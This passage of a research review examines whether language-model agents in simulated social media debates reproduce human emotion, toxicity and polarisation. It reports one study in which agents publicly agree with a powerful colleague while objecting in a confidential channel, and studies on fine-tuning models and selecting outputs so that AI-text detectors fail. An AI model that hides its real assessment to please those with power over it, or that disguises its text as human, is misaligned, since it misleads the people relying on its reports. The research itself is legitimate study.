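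People who use language models may also have become more extreme in their political positions but less hostile. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. Over the same period, comments became less toxic, enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile for toxicity.

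Wang and colleagues attribute the change in stance to comments written with a model's help, which tended to echo the post they answered. They had to estimate which comments those were from signs such as length and predictable wording. Toxicity also fell among comments that appeared to be written by people. The researchers think that politer norms spread through the forum, but something unrelated to ChatGPT could have contributed. They found no notable link between the use of language models and emotional content, so the evidence covers hostility but not emotion in general.

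### The right average and the wrong spread

Törnberg and colleagues note that an average toxicity of 0.13 is about the same as for English-language tweets from the United States. They find this encouraging, and it is, as far as averages go. But very different sets of posts can have the same average, as the following three invented sets of 100 posts show.

| Toxicity score | People | Calm agents | Overshooting agents |
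|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average** | **0.13** | **0.13** | **0.37** |

The calm agents match the human average for toxicity exactly, but they never write a fierce post. Their typical post is more toxic than a typical human one (0.13 against 0.05), so they are not milder than people across the board. Their posts lack extremes at both ends. The overshooting agents write four times too many fierce posts and turn many harmless ones into sneers.

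If 5% of the posts in the human set are fierce, a person who reads ten at random has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one fierce post. The calm agents never write fierce posts, so the chance is zero however many of their posts the person reads.

Real platforms look roughly like the first column. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that most Twitter users in its sample had an average toxicity below 0.125, with a long tail of more toxic users. A significant fraction had still written at least one tweet scoring above 0.8.

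The share of Reddit users who count as toxic depends heavily on the threshold. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, reanalysed 18 months of data and found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one comment with a severe toxicity score of 0.9 or more. At a threshold of 0.5, the share was 33%. Extreme comments therefore come from a small minority of the users who are ever harsh. That minority is also prolific, having written a third of all comments on the site, including harmless ones.

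The 33% is the nearest human figure to Hashemi and Macy's finding that 31% of agents on Chirper had at least one post scoring above 0.5 for toxicity. The human figure counts severe toxicity, which is a stricter measure, so it would probably be higher if both groups were measured the same way. Even so, a large minority of agents in a network can evidently be harsh at times.

Most simulations don't start with much variety, though. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation of one person's answers across questions was 1.19 for the employees and 0.79 for the models. Showing the models other people's real answers didn't close the gap. The questions weren't political, but a model that avoids the ends of a job satisfaction scale may also avoid expressing strong anger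 in a debate.

Models can exaggerate the differences between groups while showing too little variety within each one. In the trait questionnaire, the two simulated parties were further apart than real parties could plausibly be, and the members of each party were nearly identical. Michailidis and colleagues cite an earlier study of survey answers in which the models' overall averages looked human, but the subgroups were more partisan than the real ones. Exaggerations on opposite sides can cancel out in the overall average.

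A simulation can produce enough hostility overall but put it in the wrong place. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) simulated the technology section of Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site with a strong far-right presence. The study used a model without the usual safety restrictions and gave each persona a level of toxicity, with only 5% of agents set to "moderately" toxic and the rest to "no" or "absolutely no". Over 30 runs, average toxicity was somewhat higher than on the real site, but opening posts were much more toxic than real ones and comments were less toxic. On Voat, many opening posts were presumably just links with a headline, and users insulted each other in the comments instead.

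## What happens to emotion over repeated turns

In a simulated debate, each message goes into the prompt for the next one. If one agent writes politely, the other has a polite message to answer, and after a few rounds both are continuing a page of courteous argument. A heated exchange could reinforce itself in the same way. Most researchers have studied how the agents' positions change over a conversation, and have found that they often converge, but few have tracked emotion from turn to turn.

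### Averaging opinions

In the simplest simulations of opinion, agents move part of the way toward each other whenever they meet. Take two agents at +0.8 and −0.8. If each moves a quarter of the way toward the other, each covers 0.4, and they end up at +0.4 and −0.4. The gap between them has halved from 1.6 to 0.8. In general, if each agent moves a fraction μ of the gap g, the new gap is

g′ = (1 − 2μ)g

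With μ at a quarter, the gap halves every round and is down to 0.05 after five.

A designer who wants disagreement to last has to change the rule, for example by limiting how much disagreement agents tolerate. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), classic work on such models found that this tolerance determines whether a population reaches consensus, forms clusters or fragments. With a limit of 1, the two agents above would always ignore each other. The memory anchors in Yang and colleagues' abortion simulation also keep opinions apart.

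Under plain averaging, the group's average never changes, and two allies who both start at 0.8 stay there. Language-model agents often do neither.

### The pull of the model's own position

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues had Republican and Democratic agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, they asked every agent to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, and kept the ratings out of the transcript so they couldn't affect the debate. A third agent, whose persona was only "You are an American", showed how the model rated each problem when it wasn't assigned a party. The main results come from GPT-3.5, which is now very old, though two other models behaved similarly.

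The default agent barely moved, and the partisans drifted toward it. On every topic except illegal immigration it leaned toward the Democrats, so the Republican agents moved much further than the Democratic ones. The same drift appeared when the researchers left the default agent out, and Republican agents became more moderate even when they talked only to each other. People in like-minded groups can instead become more polarised, as Labour and Conservative supporters did in an experiment in England that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

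One way to picture the difference is to add a second pull to the averaging rule:

x′ = x + μ(y − x) + κ(d − x)

Here x is the agent's opinion, y is its partner's, d is the model's default position and κ is the strength of the pull toward it. For two allies at 0.8, the middle term is zero. If the default is −0.2 and κ is 0.1, they move to 0.7 after one round and 0.39 after five, although neither has heard a word of disagreement. (This equation is only an illustration, and Taubenfeld and colleagues did not fit one to their data.)

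To test whether the default caused the drift, the researchers changed it. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters the training could adjust. Partisan agents shifted too, although their personas hadn't changed. In the climate debate, for instance, both parties' agents rated the problem as less serious than before.

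A newer experiment supports the idea that the lean comes from training. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues had models discuss political propositions with simulated users for five turns. They retrained one model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Wikipedia-trained version was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, while the Grokipedia-trained version was 1.2 points less likely.

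Both experiments measured positions or agreement, not tone. Drift in opinion doesn't establish that tone drifts too, though a similar pull toward the model's default tone may well make a persona's anger fade as the conversation goes on.

### The same discussions with people and agents

Convergence among agents is unrealistic only if people don't converge too. For *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), researchers put 2,792 Americans into groups of four and gave each group a statement to discuss. Everyone rated the statement from −2.5 (certainly disagree) to 2.5 (certainly agree). They then wrote a short post and chatted with another member for four minutes, did the same with each of the other two members, and rated the statement again.

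The researchers then built an agent to stand in for each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, first rating, reason for that rating and first post. GPT-4o-mini wrote everything after that. The researchers compared groups on seven of the 107 statements, and their statistics imply 31 groups of each kind.

Opinions within the human groups were as spread out at the end as at the start, but in the agent groups the spread shrank, both in the posts and in the private ratings.

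Individual people with extreme first posts did tend to move toward the middle. The correlation between starting position and change was −0.42 for people and −0.53 for agents. Some of this movement is inevitable, because someone who starts at the top of the scale can only stay there or move down. The human groups kept their spread, so other members must have moved outward. The agent groups had too little outward movement to offset the inward movement.

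A simple drift toward the model's own beliefs doesn't explain one result. Six of the seven statements were false or unsupported, such as the claim that the position of the planets at your birth can influence your personality. GPT-4o-mini presumably rejects astrology, yet the agents' posts drifted toward agreeing with such statements. Their private ratings did not change on average, so perhaps the agents were being agreeable in public.

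Chuang and colleagues also varied how much of the real conversation the agents could see. When the prompt contained everything the people had written so far, an agent's messages differed in stance from its human counterpart's by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point range. When the agents had only the first post and then read each other's messages, the difference rose to 1.30. The increase is modest, but it suggests that a conversation made entirely of generated text strays further from the human one.

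Elbouanani and colleagues found a larger difference between human and generated arguments. They rebuilt debates from Debate.org, a site where people argued over several rounds, and had a model take the opponent's place. By the last turn, the models accepted or endorsed the person's argument in about 21% of conversations. When another model wrote the arguments to fit a political persona, the figure was about 55%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the generated users kept pressing one position and could choose a side that the model already favoured. In a separate set of conversations where the researchers assigned the users' positions, acceptance still rose between the first and fifth turns, from 40% to 68% for progressive positions and from 7% to 27% for conservative ones.

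It is less clear why agents give way so readily. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers attributed convergence to an imbalance between how readily agents accept and reject arguments and, to a lesser extent, to fallacious reasoning. This differs from the more obvious explanation, sycophancy, which is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

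These experiments make it likely that disagreement fades too quickly in many simulated debates, but they measured stance, not emotion. The human discussions in *DEBATE* may not have been heated either. The participants were paid strangers, and the seven statements included "Angels are real" and a claim that regular fasting improves your health.

### Emotional appeals over five turns

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, came closer to measuring emotion. They took 131 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Two agents with different personas, who disagreed about who was to blame, argued about each dispute for up to five turns. After each turn the agents rated the blame from 1 to 5, and the debate ended early if their ratings became similar.

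A language model scored each message for Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion: *pathos* (appeals to emotion), *ethos* (appeals to credibility or authority) and *logos* (appeals to logic). The researchers compared each agent's opening response, written before it saw the other's argument, with its last. All three scores generally fell, pathos the most and logos the least, and most of the declines were statistically significant.

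The appeals to logic declined along with the appeals to emotion, so the debates shifted toward weaker argument rather than the more reasoned argument Liu and colleagues describe in one place. Part of the decline may come from debates that ended in agreement. The researchers prompted agents that agreed with their opponents to explain why, and an agent conceding the point has less reason to use any kind of persuasion. To find out, the researchers would have to report the scores separately for debates that ended in agreement and debates that ran all five turns.

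The result also lacks a human comparison. Two people arguing about a ruined wedding might also start with a moving account of what happened and end with a dry dispute over who said what. Appealing to emotion is also different from expressing it. "Imagine how lonely she felt that night" appeals strongly to emotion in a calm voice, while "I'm sick of people like you" expresses plenty of anger but would persuade almost nobody. The result is the best evidence here that emotion declines as agents argue, but it concerns how they try to persuade rather than how angry they sound.

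Agents with left-libertarian personas used more emotional appeals than authoritarian ones, as did agents described as open or agreeable. But the decline over the debate was broadly similar across personas.

### What agents write off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether an audience changes what an agent writes. On every turn, each agent wrote one public message to its partner and one that the prompt described as confidential. Only the public message entered the conversation. The agents debated whether to promote a candidate, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific paper.

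In some versions, the prompt gave one agent a reason to keep its partner happy. A junior scientist, for example, learned that the senior co-author would soon lead the committee deciding on tenure. The agent's public and confidential decisions differed on about 40% of turns when it had such a reason, compared with about 3% when it didn't. The agent often agreed in public and objected in private, so agreement in a transcript doesn't always mean the conversation has changed the model's answer.

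The study covers 750 debates with ten models, but it reports emotion for only four of them. The researchers picked these four as examples of different patterns, so they can't tell us how common each pattern is. An emotion classifier with the usual seven labels, including neutral, gave these results:

| Debate | Public messages | Confidential messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, climate bill | Mostly neutral | More emotional, especially in the middle turns |
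| GPT-OSS-120B, scientific paper | Mostly neutral after a slightly positive start | Mostly neutral after a slightly sad start |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, climate bill | More restrained | More emotional, with some anger and sadness |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, promotion | Mostly neutral for the agent under pressure | Strongly emotional, with a peak of fear |

The public messages were therefore more muted in three of the four debates. The Gemini 3.1 Pro debate is especially useful because neither agent's position differed between the two channels, yet the model wrote with more emotion when promised confidentiality in the prompt.

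Emotion did not fall steadily over the five turns. In the DeepSeek debate it rose and then fell in the confidential messages, and in the Flash-Lite debate it stayed high after the agent had publicly given in. This differs from the decline in emotional appeals that Liu and colleagues found, but four hand-picked debates aren't enough to contradict their finding.

The labels also make the confidential messages sound more dramatic than they were. On the turn when fear peaked, the agent used the language of a personnel file, writing that it remained "concerned" about the candidate's lack of "sustained, independent execution".

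Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues rightly avoid treating the confidential channel as the agent's true feelings. A promise of confidentiality is one more instruction, and in training text people who write in confidence tend to confess doubts and fears. The four debates do suggest that these models could write an emotional version and that the presence of a reader changed which version they wrote. But the readers were colleagues with some power over the agent, whereas a person with an angry crowd of followers may have good reason to be *more* emotional in public.

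### When agents polarise

Agents' opinions can also grow further apart as they talk. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of thousands of agents that formed relationships, talked about political issues and developed shared or opposing opinions. The agents polarised in a way the researchers describe as human-like. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) also found that agents in echo chambers could move toward extreme positions. The outcome depended on the number of agents in a discussion, their personas, their starting opinions and whether they gave reasons.

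Taubenfeld and colleagues saw the reverse when Republican agents talked to each other. Group size may partly explain the difference, as their debates involved only two or three agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's individual biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences. These effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a drift between two agents doesn't reliably predict what a thousand will do.

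Two agents debating each other can also keep disagreeing. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' debates without added pressure, the two agents publicly agreed on fewer than 3% of turns with nine of the ten models, and on 12% with the tenth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models are much newer than GPT-3.5, and each agent had a job that gave it a reason to disagree. The agents also had only two options to choose from, so one that had become much less sure of its position would still count as opposed.

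So language-model agents don't always end up agreeing. But the polarisation that Piao and colleagues describe is a division of opinion. A study would challenge the claim that simulated debates are calm only if it showed that the messages became angrier or more contemptuous as the camps formed.

### What these debates leave out

On a real platform, an angry post may earn its author hundreds of likes. The agents in the studies by Taubenfeld and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, and in *DEBATE*, received no such reward. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues did test a social reward for agreeing with a powerful colleague, and agents accommodated that colleague in public. When Elbouanani and colleagues tested models with generated users who had political personas, the models accepted 59% of emotional arguments by the last turn, against 52% of factual ones. That small advantage might encourage a person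 to be more emotional next time, but an agent wouldn't learn from it unless the program put the response into a later prompt.

Insults can also heat up a debate if people answer them with worse ones. Suppose each reply is 70% as heated as the message before it. If the first message is at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fifth reply is at about 0.15. If each reply is even slightly more heated than the last, the exchange escalates instead. Indirect evidence suggests that exchanges between agents cool down. Most replies to negative posts on Moltbook were neutral, and the toxic agents that Hashemi and Macy studied clustered less than toxic people do. A direct test would give an agent the same argument with and without an insult, then follow both conversations for several turns.

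Researchers have tested group loyalty more directly. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites two papers by Messi Lee from the same year, one reporting that agents trust members of their own group more, and the other that they reproduce "minimal-group" bias, the human tendency to favour people who share even an arbitrary label. Agents with partisan personas also mostly follow their own side. But this loyalty needn't produce anger on the group's behalf. Taubenfeld and colleagues' Republican agents shared a party and a position, and talking to each other still made them more moderate.

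Fatigue would be hard to see in any of these experiments. People can become short-tempered after arguing for hours, or stop caring. A model doesn't get tired, although a very long transcript might change its output in other ways. The *DEBATE* discussions had three rounds, and the debates of Liu and colleagues, Elbouanani and colleagues and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues had at most five turns, so none of them could show what happens by the fortieth reply.

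People can also leave a real debate, but every agent in Taubenfeld and colleagues' simulated debates had to speak when its turn came. Departures can also be missing from data on real debates, since Elbouanani and colleagues removed Debate.org debates that one side had forfeited. Some simulations do let agents change whom they talk to. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues describe a design in which language models update the agents' opinions, write their posts and change their connections.

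A discussion can get angrier without anyone in it getting angrier, if calm people leave faster than angry ones. For example, suppose a thread starts with 20 angry people and 80 calm ones, and each round 10% of the angry people and 30% of the calm ones leave. After three rounds, about 15 angry people and 27 calm ones remain, so the angry share has risen from 20% to 35%. If angry people left faster instead, the thread would get calmer. A simulation that makes all 100 agents reply every round keeps the share at 20%, however realistically each agent writes.

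## What makes simulated posts more emotional, and what it costs

Researchers have tried to make generated posts more lifelike by showing the model real posts, training it further, choosing among several drafts, writing an emotional state into the prompt, and altering the model's activations. All of these methods change the text, but not all make it more emotional. Few researchers have compared the emotion in the generated posts with the emotion in real people's posts.

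### The computational Turing test

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, ran the software-based test that Bouleimen and colleagues cite. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, wrote one-sentence replies to real messages in the voice of real users. They imitated 250 users from X, 492 from the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 clusters of similar accounts from Bluesky, with 20 replies for each. The researchers trained a classifier to tell generated replies from human ones and tested it on texts it hadn't seen. Half of those texts were written by humans, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

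The researchers tried five set-ups, each of which kept everything from the one before:

1. a plain request for a short reply
2. a persona, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the user's earlier replies
3. ten of the user's earlier replies, as examples of style
4. context retrieved from the user's earlier posts
5. fine-tuning, which means training the model further, in this case on real replies

Adding the persona to the plain request made almost no difference to the classifier's accuracy, and some models became slightly easier to spot. With only the persona, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The style examples then cut its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the retrieved context cut it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made several assistant models harder to detect but made some base models easier to detect.

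The examples show the model how a person writes, including sentence length and use of capitals, which a description leaves out. The past tweets that Nudo and colleagues used do the same.

Text from base models was harder to detect than text from assistant versions, which supports the idea that post-training gives text a recognisable style. With the best set-ups, the classifier's accuracy for base models was mostly between 75% and 85%. But two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the models whose topics and emotional vocabulary differed most from people's. Switching to either model would make simulated posts harder to detect, but not necessarily closer to people's in emotion.

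Most of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better than the small ones. It dates from 2024, so we can't infer much from its result about the leading models of late 2026.

Detection accuracy is also a poor measure of emotional realism. A classifier, like the readers in Bouleimen and colleagues' study, gets little help from anger because most human replies aren't angry. If 20% of human replies were angry, and a model never wrote an angry one but otherwise matched people, the classifier would be right only 60% of the time. Another model could match human anger and still be detected because it uses longer words.

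### Why toxicity and emotion remained clues

To find out what distinguished the models' text from human text, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word count, emojis and toxicity scores. They also counted words in 194 categories, including positive and negative emotion.

With the persona alone, toxicity was among the most useful features for telling simulated posts from real ones for nearly every model. Hashtags and emojis were also strong clues on X. The best set-ups made hashtags and emojis much less useful, while toxicity moved up the ranking on X and Reddit. They also reduced the number of word categories in which people and models differed on X from between 15 and 20 to seven, and only three of the nine models still showed any difference. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion still differed on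 Reddit.

After the improvements, Pagan and colleagues' ranking puts average word length first on all three platforms, so their claim that emotional language is the clearest marker of artificial text is a little too strong.

Toxicity rose in the ranking, but the gap in toxicity between real and simulated posts may still have narrowed. A feature's importance is relative to the others, so when hashtags stop being a clue, the classifier relies more on the remaining features. The ranking also doesn't show the direction of the gap. The models may have been milder than real users, or more toxic, as Google's models were when Nudo and colleagues gave them people's past tweets.

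Pagan and colleagues didn't test why toxicity is hard to copy, but part of the reason may be that it is rare. Nearly any sample of ten replies will show how long a user's sentences are. But if 5% of the user's replies are toxic, most samples of ten will contain no toxic replies, so the model has no example of how the user writes when furious. Someone who swears once a month also does so in response to something, so the model has to predict which messages would provoke the swearing as well as copy it.

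### Choosing one reply out of twenty

A researcher can also generate many replies and keep the best one. In the final part of the test, Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 candidates per message and selected from them in two ways. One method picked the candidate closest in meaning to the person's actual reply. The other picked the candidate that the feature-based classifier was most likely to classify as human.

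The table gives the median similarity in meaning to the person's real reply, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Platform | Persona only | Best set-up, no selection | Chosen for meaning | Chosen to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

(For Bluesky without selection, the paper gives both 0.28 and 0.26.)

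Choosing replies that sounded human usually lowered detection by another 5 to 10 points, but those replies matched the person's meaning less closely than replies written from a persona alone. Choosing replies for their meaning brought them much closer to what the person had said but didn't reliably make them harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching the person's meaning are competing goals.

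The table suggests a weaker conclusion, that within a set of 20 candidates, sounding human and matching the meaning are closer to unrelated than opposed. Most of the loss in meaning happened before any selection, when the researchers added examples and context to the prompt. Picking the most human-sounding candidate then changed the similarity by only 0.01 on X and Reddit, and raised it on Bluesky. The two methods also chose the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5%. If the goals were opposed, the overlap should have been lower than that.

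Part of the loss may also come from style. People often answer a political post with something short and offhand, and a reply like "lol sure" isn't close in meaning to anything. A model that learns to write such replies will sound more human and score worse on similarity. There is also no human ceiling for these scores, and two replies by the same person to the same tweet on different days might not be very similar either.

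A more basic limitation of choosing for meaning is that it requires the real reply, which doesn't exist if the simulated debate never took place. Choosing replies that sound human doesn't require a real reply, but it favors angry replies only to the extent that the classifier treats anger as a sign of a human author.

### Fine-tuning that fooled detectors

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*. They started with 11,000 human tweets on eleven controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and four models wrote new tweets from the summaries. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets and repeated the exercise. (They call the models "base models" before this step, but these were ordinary assistant models.)

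Fine-tuning GPT-4o cut the best detector's accuracy from 99.9% to 71.6%. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

Much of the apparent contradiction with Pagan and colleagues' results comes from the choice of detector. The 71.6% is for a detector trained on output from the same fine-tuned model it was tested on, as was the classifier in the computational Turing test. Commercial tools lack this advantage. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, about the size of most of Pagan and colleagues' models, the specially trained detector was right 80.3% of the time, which is within the 75% to 85% that Pagan and colleagues found for their best base models.

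The two teams still disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. One explanation is that Pagan and colleagues' models had less to gain from it, because their prompts already included ten style examples and retrieved context. Dawkins and colleagues' models had only a summary. An example helped in their study too. When they gave the ordinary GPT-4o a human tweet and asked for variations on it, the best detector's accuracy was 86.7% instead of 99.9%. They also fine-tuned only assistant models, the type that gained most from fine-tuning in the computational Turing test.

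The tasks also differed. To write a tweet from a summary, the model had to express a given view plausibly. In the computational Turing test, it had to sound like a particular user replying to a particular message, without being told what that user thought of the message.

Fine-tuning also changed how often the models used offensive language. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used slightly less than people did, with an effect size of −0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. Afterward, the effect size was 0.02. This measure counts words from a list, so it shows how often offensive words appear but not how strong they are, and the model may have aimed them at the wrong targets. The training tweets were on random topics, so the model could have learned how often people swear on Twitter without learning what makes them swear about abortion.

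### Writing an emotional state into the prompt

Some designers store an emotional state for each agent as numbers, which they update during the simulation and include in the prompt. The methods described so far don't specify an agent's emotions.

Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, did this for 100 agents reacting to an anti-immigration march in Dublin over 15 simulated days. Each agent has a mood from −1 to 1, which starts at 0 and changes once a day:

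new mood = 0.8 × old mood + shock

The shock is −0.1 if the day's news contains a threatening word such as "arson" or "deportation", and 0.04 if it doesn't. One day of threatening news lowers the mood to −0.1, and a second lowers it to −0.18. The mood then goes into the prompt with the agent's beliefs, memories and writing quirk, and the model writes a post of up to 40 words.

Working through the rule shows how little emotion it allows. If every day brought threatening news, the mood would level off at −0.5, because 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.1 is −0.5 again. No agent can ever reach the bottom half of the negative range. All the agents also see the same headline and receive the same shock, so on any given day the far-right agents and the pro-immigration agents are in an identical mood. A story about deportations even lowers the mood of agents who want deportations. (Agents do differ in "emotional reactivity",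 but this affects how far the news changes their beliefs, not their mood.)

A single mood number also can't distinguish sadness from anger. The prompt in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a simulation of moving crowds, gives each agent separate values for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal, and has the model update both. These two values separate anger from sadness but not from fear, which is also unpleasant and aroused. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a third value, dominance, which is how much in control someone feels and is typically higher in anger than in fear.

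Fu and colleagues also link agents' emotions to memory and let the emotions change at two speeds, so a grudge can outlast a flash of temper. Their agents' emotions were more continuous over time. The agents became more believable on stronger models, but sometimes less believable on smaller ones. They also followed social norms slightly less, which may be an improvement if the aim is a realistic argument.

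The most relevant test is recent and concerns *Roe v. Wade*. Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, created 537 American and Canadian personas and had GPT-4o-mini write their posts over ten rounds. Each persona gets a baseline level of eight emotions, calculated from its personality. The program then adjusts anger, disgust, sadness and fear for the event:

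adjusted emotion = baseline − 0.25 × salience × stance

Salience is how much the event matters to the persona, from 0 to 1. Stance runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). One left-wing persona, Ethan Roberts, has a stance of −0.965 on the ruling and a salience of 0.81, so each of the four emotions rises by 0.25 × 0.81 × 0.965, or about 0.2.

Marigliano and colleagues compared five prompts. The simplest contained only demographic details, and the fullest added moral values, personality and the adjusted emotions. Average emotional intensity rose from 0.086 with the simplest prompt to 0.288 with the fullest. In the *Roe* posts, fear rose from 0.060 to 0.457 and sadness from 0.100 to 0.566, but anger fell from 0.227 to 0.100.

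The formula can't explain the fall in anger, because it changes anger by exactly as much as fear and sadness. Something else in the fullest prompt, such as the added moral values or personality, may have reduced it. The model may also tend to express mixed strong negative emotions as worry and grief, which would fit habits learned in post-training. The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports average anger about *Roe* as about 0.24 in both countries but never above 0.05 in any type of community, and both can't be true of the same posts.

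Intensity here is the average of a classifier's scores for eight emotions, so a rise in it doesn't mean that readers would find the posts more intense. A post with several moderate emotions can score higher than one with strong anger alone. For example, a post that scores 0.5 each for fear, sadness, trust and hope, and 0 for the rest, gets an intensity of 0.25, while a post that scores 0.95 for anger and 0 for everything else gets 0.12.

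This study compares its agents with real people, using the reactions that Facebook users clicked on links about the same events. Those reactions don't correspond to the eight emotions, so Marigliano and colleagues compared patterns across groups. Some patterns matched, such as anger about *Roe*, which declined with age and was stronger on the left. But right-leaning Facebook users clicked "Haha" more often than left-leaning ones, while right-leaning agents were mainly less emotional overall. The agents seem to have missed the mockery, which is a common way to be hostile without sounding angry. Marigliano and colleagues conclude that their agents express too little anger.

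In this study, emotional-state variables and the other additions made emotion more frequent but moved the posts away from anger. The results don't show whether the emotions became stronger.

### Changing emotion inside the model

Instead of describing an emotion in the prompt, a researcher can push the model's activations in that emotion's direction, using vectors like those Hollowell mapped. This is called steering. If *a* is the model's activation at some layer, *v* the emotion's vector and λ the strength of the push, the new activation is

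a′ = a + λv

The parameters stay the same, and setting λ back to 0 restores the original model. The method requires access to the activations, so outside researchers can't normally use it on a commercial model they reach through a company's servers. It also might not have worked, because, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, being able to read an emotion from the activations doesn't guarantee that shifting them will put it into the text.

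In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) calculated vectors from labelled Reddit comments, much as Hollowell did from stories. They used these vectors to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and 190 participants rated the emotions in its texts on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at the strongest setting |
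|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

This is the clearest evidence that any of these methods changes the *strength* of emotion, because readers rated strength directly. Anger more than tripled but stayed below the middle of the scale. It lagged behind disgust and fear even though the researchers had 5,682 angry comments and fewer than 900 for each of the other two, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap.

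Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand, including those rated in the right-hand column. Diallo and colleagues recommend a setting of about 0.15, which preserved comprehensibility. Joy peaked at 4.63, just below the strongest setting.

Steering toward anger may also change the kind of emotion. As the steering grew stronger, an automatic classifier's anger score for the texts rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Either the steering produced a mixture of anger and disgust, or the classifier misclassified one as the other. Human readers could see the anger, but a researcher who relied on the classifier alone would have concluded that the steering had barely worked.

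Newer work by Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, reports similar gains from steering three assistant models toward eight emotions. At the strongest setting, the anger score rose from 65 to 83 for the smaller Qwen model and from 67 to 86 for the larger one. Stronger steering didn't always raise the score. Llama's disgust score went from 51 to 62 at the weakest setting, fell to 54 at the middle one and rose to 63 at the strongest. One step in the published method is puzzling because it subtracts the average shift for each emotion, which is the part that the scenarios have in common and so presumably the emotion itself. The researchers' code may differ slightly from the formulas.

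Both studies show that steering can increase emotion, but not what level would match people's writing. An anger rating of 3.10 could be too low for a tweet about *Roe* and far too high for a comment on a restaurant review. Diallo and colleagues asked for text closer to the restaurant comment.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared steered text with real people's writing in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, though in maths tutoring rather than politics. They extracted a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's and steered a model toward the user while it played a confused student. The similarity of its writing to real students' rose from 2.10 to 2.33 on a 5-point scale, but the way it interacted with the tutor didn't improve.

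The table shows the share of messages that contained three typical student behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |

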